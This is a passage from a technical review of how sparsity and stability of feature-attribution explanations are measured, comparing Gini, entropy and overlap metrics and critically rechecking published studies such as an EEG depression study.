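| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

On Fashion-MNIST, switching from the plain gradient to Integrated Gradients raises the Gini coefficient by 0.23, slightly more than adversarial training does. The coefficient therefore depends on the model, the explanation method and the data, so a comparison is informative only if two of the three stay fixed. For the normally trained networks, the plain gradients have Gini coefficients not far above the 0.41 expected from noise.

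The gains came with a drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%, a much larger loss than in the earlier study. In all six comparisons, the explanations also became less stable relative to the model's output, so a small change to the input could change them a good deal while the output barely moved. This is different from stability between folds. Bhusal and colleagues reduced this instability by smoothing the network's internal activity, which left the Ginis almost unchanged.

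More recent papers also use the Gini to compare explanation methods on the same model, where a method's design can determine the result in advance. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for groups of pixels that jointly affect the prediction. It gives attribution only to pixels in five groups of limited size. Its maps are sparser than those of competing methods, but part of that advantage comes from the limit on the groups.

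### How toolkits compute it

The toolkits Quantus and Xplique both implement the Gini coefficient under the name "sparseness" and treat a higher value as better. Quantus takes absolute values and by default divides them by the largest one, which has no effect on the Gini. Xplique's *Sparseness* also uses absolute values, but for colour images it first averages the scores over the colour channels, so scores with opposite signs cancel out. Suppose one pixel has channel scores of 3, −3 and 0 and another has 1, 1 and 1. Averaging first gives 0 and 1, with a Gini of 0.5. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 2 and 1, with a Gini of 0.17. An example in the Quantus documentation takes absolute values first, so the two toolkits can give different results for the same attributions.

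The sorting order is another source of error. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) gives the first formula above but sorts the scores in descending order, which reverses the sign. Fold 1 would then have a Gini of −0.34. A negative value means the scores were sorted in the wrong order, because the formula can't produce one from absolute scores in ascending order.

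The Gini coefficient also depends on which scores are included. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines it over only the top $k$ scores. For fold 1, using only the top three features gives 0.16 instead of 0.34, because this excludes the low scores that made the profile uneven.

The units need to match as well. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 explanation methods for models that read documents. Methods that perturb the input score whole groups of features at once, while gradient methods score every pixel separately. The researchers therefore sum the scores within each word or image patch before they compare methods. Without this step, a gradient map would usually have the higher Gini because its scores can vary within a patch. The summed scores keep their signs, so positive and negative scores within a patch can cancel here too.

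### Other measures of sparsity and concentration

The most common alternative is the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{|c_j|}{\sum_m |c_m|}$$

Xplique's *Complexity* implements entropy in this form. It is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and $\log N$ when all the scores are equal, so it runs opposite to the Gini. Low entropy and a high Gini are therefore the better scores in papers that report both, such as *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a comparison of explanation methods for climate science. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls entropy convenient to compute but questions whether it matches what people find complex, a doubt that also applies to the Gini.

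Entropy is hard to compare between inputs of different lengths. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) explains one time series both as a sequence of time points and as a set of half as many frequencies. A plot of the scores suggests that the time explanation is more concentrated, but its entropy is higher, at 3.50 compared with 3.35 for frequency. Doubling the number of values raises the maximum entropy by log 2, or about 0.69, far more than the difference of 0.15. Relative to its own maximum, the time explanation's entropy is lower, so it is the more concentrated one, consistent with the plot.

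Some papers turn scores into shares with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores first, so the shares depend on the scores' units. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* defines entropy this way. In fold 1, feature A holds 40% of the attribution. After a softmax, it would hold 93% if the original scores add up to 20, but only 24% if they add up to 1.

The Hoyer measure came second in the comparison by Hurley and Rickard, failing only the cloning test:

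$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

The normalized Gini runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Copying every feature in fold 1 lowers it from 0.27 to 0.22. But when the number of features is fixed, as it is across folds, the normalized Gini has all six properties and is as defensible as the ordinary Gini.

Counting the features above a threshold is simpler, but the count depends on the threshold and on the scale of the scores. In the example's raw profiles, four features score at least 0.10 in fold 1 and three do in fold 2, although four features hold at least 10% of the total in both. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes a more meaningful count, effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top features a model needs to keep its expected loss within a chosen tolerance. Unlike the other measures here, it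 requires running the model, so it also reflects whether the model depends on the top features.

Top-k share, the fraction of total attribution that comes from the $k$ leading features, is the easiest measure to explain to a non-specialist. It is a single point on the Lorenz curve, whereas the Gini summarises the whole curve. In the example, the top-2 share is 65% in every fold.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, subtract the lowest score in a map from every score, then divide the highest resulting score by the mean. They wanted a measure that depends on the scores themselves, because two popular tests of faithfulness use only their order. To show this, they sharpened one attribution map step by step without changing the ranking of its pixels. Both tests gave the same result at each step, even though the maps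 came to look very different.

The measures disagree about the two profiles with equal Ginis:

| Measure | Fold 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 9) | More concentrated when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Higher |
| Entropy divided by log N | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Lower |
| Hoyer | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.69 | Higher |
| Share of the top feature | 40% | 50% | 75% | Higher |
| Maximum over mean, lowest score subtracted | 2.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | Higher |
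| Features with a non-zero score | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Lower |

Entropy and the count of non-zero scores rank the profile with zeros higher, while the Hoyer measure and the two measures that depend on the top score rank the one with a dominant feature higher. Subtracting the lowest score from every score can change a profile drastically. It turns (1, 1, 1, 9) into (0, 0, 0, 8), which gets the highest possible value even though three features shared a quarter of the original attribution.

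### Sparse but unfaithful

If a model relies on many features about equally, its attributions should have a low Gini coefficient, and an explanation with a high one would misrepresent the model. The toolkits' rule that a higher Gini is better therefore needs to be paired with a separate check of faithfulness. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports the Gini only as a descriptive statistic, separately from its faithfulness tests.

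Rezaei and Liu show what can go wrong without such a check. They applied nine explanation methods to two neural networks on eight time-series data sets. Their sparsity measure, which is not the Gini, also subtracts the lowest score first, and it ranks maps of the same length in the same order as the maximum-over-mean measure does. To test faithfulness, they set every point with non-negligible attribution to a default value and counted how often the predicted class changed.

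LIME picked out only a few points on most data sets, so its explanations were very sparse, but removing those points usually didn't change the prediction. For one of the networks, a ResNet, the prediction changed in at most 26% of cases on seven of the eight data sets. With occlusion, it changed in 57% to 100% of cases across all eight. On the remaining data set, which records the use of electrical devices, LIME reached 70% with a sparsity of 0.76, while occlusion reached 100% with a sparsity of 0.24. Ranking the two methods by sparsity alone would have put LIME first, even though it was less faithful.

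The test is somewhat unfair to sparse explanations, because replacing fewer points leaves more of the signal for the model to use. Replacing the same number of points for every method would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also used LIME's default settings, and the result depended on how they represented the data. On one set of heart recordings, LIME changed 1% of the ResNet's predictions when it explained the time points themselves, but 74% when it explained the differences between successive points.

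## Comparing explanation methods with these measures

An explanation method can look more stable than others simply because it was applied to more stable models or easier samples. A fair comparison uses the same fitted models, samples and score processing for every method.

### The same models, samples and processing

Suppose a study pairs permutation importance with a random forest and SHAP with a neural network. If the permutation profiles vary less between folds, the cause could be the forest or the explanation method. Training one model per fold and explaining it with every method removes this ambiguity.

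The number of models behind each profile also has to be the same for every explanation method. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compares two ways to explain a group of models: explaining each model and averaging the scores, or averaging the models' predictions and explaining the combined model. The second way consistently gave more similar rankings across folds, so a study that used it for only one explanation method would give that method an unfair advantage.

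Processing includes taking absolute values before averaging and summing scores over the same units, such as electrodes or image patches. Methods with a random element also need repeated runs on each model. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and SHAP's background samples separately. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their smaller data sets (392 and 988 people), while redrawing the background changed them more on the larger ones (about 45,000 people). In a comparison on a large data set, SHAP could therefore appear less stable than a method without randomness mainly because its background sample was small.

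Stability across folds and agreement between methods need separate figures. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, separately measures stability across training runs and agreement between methods, both with cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other. The paper takes high agreement as a sign that the features truly matter, but notes that disagreement isn't necessarily bad, because methods can capture different aspects of a model.

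Agreement between methods is weak evidence if the methods are very similar. Padi and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.989 and 0.996 between the rankings from their two variants of TreeSHAP, which share most of their calculation. Cosine similarity also tends to be high by chance when all the scores are non-negative. Folds 1 and 3 of the five-feature example have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but randomly shuffling the scores in one of them would still give 0.73 on average.

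### Baselines, uncertainty and faithfulness

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 methods on eight image data sets, using the same 256 correctly classified images per data set for every method. It also checked whether each method beat a baseline that gives each pixel a random score. It drew these scores once per image, which is enough for judging individual attribution maps. A baseline for stability across folds needs a new random ranking in each fold, because reusing the same ranking would give a Kendall's tau of 1.

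To estimate uncertainty, researchers can repeat the whole cross-validation with new random folds. Each repetition gives one mean tau or overlap per method, which avoids treating the ten overlapping pairs of folds as independent. Because all the methods explain the same models, researchers should compare them within each repetition. Suppose two methods average 0.70 and 0.66, and both figures vary by about 0.06 between repetitions. The ranges overlap, but if the first method scores higher in all ten repetitions, the difference probably doesn't depend on how the data were divided.

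Because the repetitions reuse the same patients or images, it takes several data sets to show that the difference would hold for new ones. Gevaert's team compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation. By most of their tests, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images by almost all of the tests.

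Those tests mostly measure faithfulness, which needs to be compared alongside stability. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels step by step with a neutral value and records how fast the model's output for the predicted class falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels back. Infidelity changes the input, uses the attributions to predict the change in output, and compares that prediction with the actual change.

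The results of different tests correlated only weakly, and the choice of filler also mattered. When insertion added the most important pixels first, scores with a constant filler and scores with random filler had a correlation of only 0.54 on ImageNet. Researchers should therefore choose the test and the filler before they see which method scores best.

### How concentration affects stability

A concentrated profile often has a few scores well above the rest and many small, noisy ones. This tends to raise the Jaccard overlap at small $k$ and lower tau over all the features.

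Take two methods that explain the same models with 20 features. Method P gives most of the attribution to three features, always in the same order, and ranks the other 17 at random in each fold. Method Q spreads the attribution gradually. Its first four features change places at random, as do the next four, and so on, but no feature leaves its group of four. The average results for two folds are:

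| | Tau | Jaccard overlap, k = 3 | Jaccard overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P (concentrated) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Method Q (gradual) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Random rankings | 0 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

P looks far more stable at $k = 3$ and far less stable on the other two measures. Its overlap at $k = 10$ is just above chance because seven of the ten features come from the noisy tail. If a study reported only one of these columns, its choice of measure would determine which method looked more stable.

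The pattern has exceptions. If P set the 17 small scores to exactly zero, tau-b would leave out the pairs among them and rise from 0.28 to 1, so rounding small scores can change tau-b substantially. A concentrated profile can also have unstable top ranks, for example when most of the attribution shifts between two near-copies of a feature.

Reporting each method's Gini coefficient next to its stability helps readers recognise such cases. Plotting the overlap and its chance level together against $k$ is even more informative, because P's curve would drop sharply after the third feature.

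### A large test on tabular data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, carried out one of the broadest tests of stability. For feature importance, they used 13 classification and 13 regression data sets, with between 7 and more than 13,000 features. They split each data set at random 100 times, using 70% for training each time. Their main results cover 13 combinations of model and explanation method. They measured agreement by average overlap to depth 10, and their online dashboard also offers Jaccard overlap and a top-k version of Kendall's tau.

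No method was the most stable on every data set. Random forests had the most stable rankings on average, with either built-in or permutation importance, while SHAP and the neural-network methods had the least stable. A method's stability could also vary widely between data sets. Logistic ridge regression had an overlap of 0.81 on one genetic data set but 0.22 on another, called DNase. On DNase, permutation importance for a random forest had an overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3.

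In classification, the overlap between different methods was mostly only 0.2 to 0.3. A linear support vector machine and logistic ridge regression made the same prediction in 92% of cases, yet the overlap between their rankings was 0.34.

Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method. The neural networks for classification trained for only two passes through the data, so their unstable rankings may come from unfinished training. The paper also describes summing or averaging the scores of individual samples without mentioning absolute values. If the scores kept their signs, positive and negative scores could have cancelled out and left noisy profiles, especially for SHAP.

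The chance level also differs greatly between the data sets. For random rankings of $d$ features, the expected average overlap to depth 10 is $5.5/d$ when $d$ is at least 10. That is 0.42 for the wine data, with 13 features, and about 0.001 for a genetic data set with 4,088. Gan and colleagues report higher stability for regression than for classification, and name the wine, bike rental and computer-hardware data among the sets that did better. These have only 13, 13 and 7 features, so part of their advantage is due to chance.

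They also conclude that accuracy and stability are not associated. They tested whether the more accurate methods on each data set were also more stable, and found a significant relationship in only two of the 13 data sets for each task. They also tested whether each method was more stable on the data sets where it was more accurate, and found no significant relationship. On the wine data, for example, the accuracy score was about 0.5 and the stability about 0.9.

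The tests could have missed a moderate relationship. With 13 points per test and a correction for 13 tests, a correlation had to reach about 0.74 to count as significant. In regression, every method's fitted line sloped upwards. The study therefore gives good reason not to infer stability from accuracy, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

### Stability when the image changes

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the image. They applied five changes to about 70,000 images: rotation by 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, increased brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. They compared the attributions before and after each change for four explanation methods and four networks.

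The comparison used only pairs of images for which the network predicted the same class. An attribution explains a particular prediction, so if the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog", the attribution should change too. Counting that change as instability would mistake the network's sensitivity for a flaw in the explanation method. The filter also keeps the same pairs for every method, because it depends only on the network and the change to the image.

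The suite uses three measures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps. Spearman's correlation compares the ranking of all 150,528 values, and Jaccard overlap compares the top 100. The overall score is the average of the three, after rescaling Spearman's correlation to run from 0 to 1. A random ranking then scores 0.5, so the table below converts the correlations back to their usual scale:

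| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Spearman, ImageNet | Jaccard, ImageNet | Overall, ImageNet | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

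GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines. Grad-CAM ranks first on every measure and data set. The order of the other three methods depends on the measure. LIME ranks last overall because of its low structural similarity, but it has higher Jaccard overlap than Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP on all three data sets.

Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from how it produces its maps. The researchers suggest that its coarse 7 × 7 grid absorbs small disturbances, and the smoothness of the enlarged maps also raises the rank agreement expected by chance. Comparing all four methods at the same coarse resolution would be fairer.

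The suite also compares the maps for rotated and shifted images pixel by pixel without undoing the movement, so a method that followed the object perfectly would get a lower stability score. This undermines the paper's conclusion that geometric changes make attributions less stable than changes in brightness or noise do.

The averages also include conditions with very little data. In the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, only rotation and noise kept a large share of the pairs, while shifts kept less than 1% for every network. The paper states that each condition retained at least 553 pairs, but a retention rate below 0.1% would leave fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet images. Under rotation and noise alone, Grad-CAM still leads on all three data sets, with averages of 0.76 and 0.88 on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are nearly tied on CIFAR-10.

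### Genes that predict cancer survival

Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) compare six methods in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, using the Kuncheva index, the overlap measure that corrects for chance. They trained one type of neural network to predict survival from the activity of 2,000 genes in 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer. For each cancer, they ran five-fold cross-validation ten times and took the top 100 genes from each of the 50 models.

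This design meets several of the conditions above. All six methods explained the same models, and the significance tests used the 15 cancers, not the 50 overlapping models, as the independent cases. Every feature list had the same length and was drawn from the same pool of candidates, so the index can be compared between cancers.

DeepSHAP was the most stable method overall. Its median index was above 0.41 for lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, so two lists typically shared at least 44 of their 100 genes. Permutation importance had a median of about 0.02 across the cancers, or roughly seven shared genes, compared with five for random lists.

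Zuo and colleagues argue that permutation importance fails because shuffling one gene breaks its links with other genes and gives the network combinations that never occur in patients. Most of the scores may also simply be noise, because shuffling one of 2,000 genes that carry overlapping information hardly affects the predictions, and a test fold contains only about 60 to 180 patients. This failure contrasts with the test by Gan's team, where permutation importance for random forests was among the most stable methods.

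To test whether stable methods find more meaningful genes, the researchers then counted how many of the top 100 genes had a significant link with survival when tested one at a time. DeepSHAP's top 100 included a median of 37.5 such genes. Across the study, more stable explanations contained more of these genes, even after the researchers adjusted for model accuracy. They conclude that stability can serve as a practical proxy for biological validity.

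Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and permutation importance don't fit this pattern. LRP, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer, was moderately stable, while permutation importance produced almost random lists of genes. Yet LRP found a median of about 26 survival-linked genes, fewer than the median of about 29 from permutation importance. LRP's genes did have the most support in four cancer databases, so the comparison also depends on what counts as meaningful.

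The test of validity is not independent either, because the study used the same patient cohorts to train the models and to link genes with survival. A gene strongly linked to survival in one of these cohorts will tend to appear in every fold and pass the survival test, even if the link is peculiar to that cohort. Testing the genes in patients from another source would be more convincing.

For some cancers, accuracy and stability had a correlation above 0.7. This does not necessarily contradict the findings on tabular data, because the cancer study compares models of one type within one cancer, while the tabular study compares different methods or different data sets. A fold that produces a poor model may well produce an unusual gene list, even if more accurate types of model are not more stable in general.

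### When the attribution method reverses the result

Studies also use stability to compare networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that such claims hold only for the attribution method used. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage that adjusts all its layers. For this comparison, they used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

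The maps came from two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ calculates one weight for each whole activity pattern. The main measure is the Jaccard overlap of the pixels that score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
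| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

LayerCAM looks most stable by overlap on InceptionV3, while Grad-CAM++ looks most stable on DenseNet201. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99 after fine-tuning, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer one network's result over the other's.

The averages give rare classes more weight, but the reversal also appears if all five classes count equally. However, the leader changes only for pneumonia. With both methods, DenseNet201 leads for normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 leads for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The overall order reverses mainly because the gaps between the models change size from one method to the other.

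The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of attribution method. ResNet50V2, which the paper describes as a universal failure, has the highest correlation between its maps under both methods. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap but the lowest correlation. Large masks could explain the high overlap, since two unrelated masks that each cover seven eighths of an image have an overlap of about 0.78.

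The experiment also used only one training run per network. The differences are statistically significant because there are many images, but the methods could rank differently in a second run. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the network, so a change in the maps may accurately reflect a change in the network.

Elangovan and Ting recommend that studies test at least two attribution methods or limit their claims to the one they tested, and that makers of medical devices name the method when they apply for approval. Naming the method is sensible even if one doubts the experiment. A claim about the network in general requires a second method, but a hospital that will use only LayerCAM mainly needs to know how stable LayerCAM is.

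### Choosing a method by its stability

The best argument for choosing the most stable method comes from studies that look for biological causes. Researchers can't score the methods against the true list of important genes because nobody knows it, but they can check whether a gene keeps appearing when the models are trained on different patients. A gene that appears only once is a poor candidate for an expensive experiment, and the cancer study suggests that stable lists contain more genes linked to survival. Measuring stability also takes little computation once the models are trained.

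The main objection to choosing a method by its stability is that models from different folds may rely on different features. In the five-feature example, D overtakes C in fold 2. If the fold 2 model does rely more on D, a faithful method has to show the change. A method that puts C third in every fold would be wrong about that model, but would be chosen because it is more stable. The extreme case is a method that always returns the same list of features, but ordinary methods can gain stability in similar ways. Grad-CAM can gain it from its coarse grid, and SHAP from a background summarised by K-means.

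Stability is a reasonable way to choose between methods that have done about equally well on a faithfulness test with the same models, but its relevance still depends on the purpose of the explanation. Stability across folds is directly relevant to a biologist who wants features that recur across models. An auditor who has to explain why one deployed model refused a loan needs an accurate account of that model, so how other models would have ranked the features is irrelevant.

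## Checking a published comparison: five methods on EEG recordings

In their EEG study, Šarčević and Frid use all four measures to compare five explanation methods on networks that distinguish people with depression from healthy controls. Several of their conclusions about the methods don't follow from their numbers. They are more cautious about depression, calling the analysis exploratory and warning against treating the highlighted electrodes as biomarkers.

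### The design and the results

The recordings come from 140 people, each wearing 19 electrodes, or channels. Šarčević and Frid divided the people into five folds of 28 and trained one InceptionTime network per fold. InceptionTime is a convolutional network for time series that runs filters of several lengths side by side. Together, the five networks classified 128 of the 140 people correctly.

The researchers explained the networks with each method and averaged the absolute scores into one number per channel. In the table, the last column converts the Gini coefficient into the number of equal shares that would produce it:

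| Method | Sequential rank agreement | The same, by brain region | CoV | Gini | Equal shares, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.335 | 0.467 | 0.565 | 0.226 | 14.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.349 | 0.515 | 0.578 | 0.185 | 15.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.423 | 0.560 | 0.218 | 14.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.428 | 0.574 | 0.548 | 0.234 | 14.6 |
| Permutation importance | 0.303 | 0.397 | 0.561 | 0.216 | 14.9 |

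The paper uses Kendall's tau separately, to compare pairs of methods. It introduces top-k Jaccard overlap for the top 5, 10 and 15 channels but reports it only for the top 1, 3 and 5, in a test of how much Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. Changing the baseline for a given network is useful, but it doesn't measure stability across folds. The methods section also describes this test as comparing an all-zero baseline with random noise, while the results section compares the all-zero baseline with one specific to each person.

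### The lowest Gini is the most even profile

DeepSHAP's Gini coefficient of 0.185 is the lowest of the five, so by the standard formula its attributions are the most evenly distributed. Šarčević and Frid instead read the value as "a more concentrated attribution distribution".

Their reading would be right if the paper had reported 1 minus the Gini coefficient. But DeepSHAP's attribution would then amount to only 3.5 equal shares, which fits badly with the researchers' description of the DeepSHAP map for depression as broad, extending over frontal and posterior regions.

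None of the five profiles is concentrated. If the scores rose in equal steps from the weakest channel to the strongest, a Gini of 0.185 would mean that the strongest channel scores 3.2 times as much as the weakest and holds 8.0% of the total, compared with an equal share of 5.3%. With occlusion's Gini of 0.234, the strongest channel would score five times as much as the weakest and hold 8.8%. The largest difference between methods is about one equal share, or one channel out of 19.

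Part of this flatness may come from averaging over thousands of segments.

### A large CoV that hardly differs between methods

The CoVs lie between 0.548 and 0.578, and Šarčević and Frid conclude that the methods vary about equally between folds. That conclusion is reasonable, but the range is too narrow to rank the methods. With five folds, a CoV of 0.56 for a single channel has a standard error of about 0.23. If all 19 channels varied independently, their average would still have a standard error of 0.05, which is more than the entire range. Since all the methods explain the same networks, their errors may partly cancel in a direct comparison, but checking this would require the values for each fold.

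The size of the CoV matters more than the differences. A typical channel's score varies by more than half its mean, but this need not indicate severe instability. A change of scale could produce the same figure even if every network relied on the channels in identical proportions. For example, if three folds had the same total attribution, one had twice as much and one had three times as much, every channel would have a CoV of 0.56.

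A change of scale would also help explain why five quite different methods have almost the same CoV, because a network with more extreme outputs can get larger scores from several methods. This explanation isn't certain, because a very confident network could get unusually large scores from methods that explain its output before conversion to a probability, but small scores from occlusion and permutation importance. Those two methods measure changes in probability, and a very confident network's probability may barely change when part of the signal is removed.

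The networks' outputs differed between folds. In fold 4, the network classified only 23 of 28 people correctly, compared with 26 or 27 in the other folds, but its AUC was 0.98. The network therefore ranked nearly all the people with depression above nearly all the controls, and most of its errors arose because its probabilities were shifted relative to the cutoff. Such a shift differs from a change of scale, but it makes equal totals in every fold less likely.

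If the channels had equal means and varied independently with a CoV of 0.56, the Gini coefficient within a single fold would be about 0.30. The reported values are 0.19 to 0.23. If these are averages of the Ginis from separate folds, some of the variation is probably a change in scale, with all the channels rising and falling together. If they were computed from a profile already averaged over the folds, we can't use them to infer anything about scale, because averaging five such folds would reduce a Gini of 0.30 to about 0.13.

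The paper doesn't give the total attribution in each fold or specify whether the researchers scaled the profiles before computing the CoV. It also doesn't include a formula, so we don't know which divisor they used or how they averaged over channels. The CoV of the scaled profiles would show how much of the 0.56 comes from real changes in the networks' reliance on different channels.

### Two measures called sequential rank agreement

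Occlusion has the highest sequential rank agreement (0.428), which Šarčević and Frid take as evidence of consistent rankings. They cite work by Ekstrøm and others for the measure, but in that work a higher value means less agreement.

Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, start with the standard deviation of each feature's ranks across the lists. To find the agreement at depth $d$, they take every feature that is in the top $d$ of at least one list and pool the standard deviations:

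$$\text{sra}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{p \in S_d} A_p^2}$$

Here $S_d$ is the set of those features, $|S_d|$ is their number, and $A_p$ is the standard deviation of feature $p$'s ranks. Identical lists have a value of 0 at every depth. The value is measured in ranks, so 3 means a feature typically lies about three places from its average position.

Šarčević and Frid instead describe a similarity based on the overlap of the top-k lists. This is closer to average overlap, which Ekstrøm and colleagues present as a competing measure to their own. Their version compares several lists at once, so a feature counts at depth $d$ only if it is in the top $d$ of every list. Identical lists score 1.

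The five-feature example shows how easy it is to confuse the two. A's ranks in the three folds are 1, 1 and 2, which have a variance of 1/3. B, C and E also have a variance of 1/3, and D, with ranks of 4, 3 and 5, has a variance of 1. The original measure is therefore $\sqrt{(4 \times 1/3 + 1)/5}$, or 0.68. The overlaps at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, and their average is also 0.68. The two numbers match by coincidence. If the folds agreed better, the original measure would fall and the average overlap would rise.

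The values in the EEG study are almost certainly overlaps. Random rankings of 19 channels would score about 5.5 on the original measure, so the study's values of 0.3 to 0.4 would mean nearly perfect agreement. Occlusion comes first by the paper's own definition, but a reader who looked up the cited definition would conclude that it came last.

The software documentation may add to the confusion. In *SuperRanker*, the manual for their R package, Ekstrøm and Gerds (2023) list separate functions for sequential rank agreement and average overlap. But the help text for two lower-level functions describes sequential rank agreement as the number of items present in all the lists divided by the current rank, which is the overlap. Those functions also return the square of the original measure by default. Nothing indicates that Šarčević and Frid used this package, but anyone who does should check which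 function produced a number.

### Whether 0.428 is better than chance

Even with the direction settled, the overlap is hard to interpret because its chance level depends on details that the paper leaves out:

| Overlap averaged over | Chance level for 19 channels |
|---|---|
| Pairs of lists, depths 1 to 5 | 0.16 |
| Pairs of lists, depths 1 to 10 | 0.29 |
| Pairs of lists, all 19 depths | 0.53 |
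| All five lists at once, all 19 depths | 0.23 |

Occlusion's score of 0.428 would be well above chance if the researchers stopped at depth 5, but below chance if they averaged pairs of lists over all 19 depths. Permutation importance's score of 0.303 would be barely above chance at depth 10.

Every method has a higher value when the channels are combined into brain regions, but the chance level rises too, because there are fewer items to rank. With five regions, for example, the chance level using every depth would be 0.60 for pairs of lists and 0.31 for all five lists, which is 0.07 to 0.09 higher than with 19 channels. Grad-CAM's value rises by only 0.07, so its regional ranking may be no more stable than its channel ranking.

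It is also unclear which lists the measure compares. The paper introduces it as a measure of consistency between methods but reports one value per method. DeepSHAP's rankings differ most from the rest by Kendall's tau, so if the value were a method's agreement with the other methods, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance should score higher than DeepSHAP. But both score lower, so the values make more sense as agreement between folds, which is how the researchers interpret the result for occlusion.

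Average overlap has another weakness that matters for such even profiles. If one list has a different leader, the overlap of all the lists starts at 0, which affects the average at every later depth. Ekstrøm and colleagues showed this with data on 3,051 genes in leukaemia. Two methods agreed on the two leading genes, so the average overlap began at 1. When the researchers removed those genes, the average overlap curve changed completely, while their own measure stayed roughly the same from the third rank on. In the EEG study, the leading channels probably have similar scores, so a small change in them could change the overlap a lot.

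### Whether time windows make occlusion more consistent

Šarčević and Frid attribute occlusion's consistent rankings to "contiguous perturbation", meaning that occlusion hides a whole stretch of signal. Each window covers 50 of the 400 time points in a single channel, so the windows smooth a map over time but don't smooth a ranking of channels.

Permutation importance also changes the signal and records the effect on the probability. As the paper describes it, the method permutes whole channels, which is a larger disturbance than hiding an eighth of a channel. Yet it has the lowest agreement of the five methods, which suggests that disturbing long stretches of signal does not by itself make rankings consistent.

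The two methods also differ in randomness. Occlusion always replaces a window with zeros, so repeating it on the same network and segments gives the same scores. Permutation importance depends on a random shuffle, which adds noise to every fold's ranking. This noise could explain some of the gap between 0.428 and 0.303, and repeating the shuffle many times would show how much.

The researchers could test their explanation by running occlusion with windows of 10, 50 and 400 points on the same networks. If the length of the disturbance matters, agreement between folds should rise with window length. But that rise might instead come from the strength of the disturbance, because hiding more of the signal tends to change the output more. Hiding 50 scattered points instead of 50 neighbouring ones would separate the two explanations.

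### What a tau of 0.93 compares

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have the highest tau of any two methods, 0.93. They order 165 of the 171 pairs of channels the same way. Šarčević and Frid count this as strong agreement, but the two rankings probably come from closely related calculations.

Grad-CAM alone can't rank the channels in this network. It uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined the electrodes, so its map shows which moments matter but not which channels. This problem is general. *dCAM* (Boniol and Meftah, 2022) describes the explanations available for convolutional networks as poor when a recording has several dimensions, and proposes an activation map that also shows which dimension matters.

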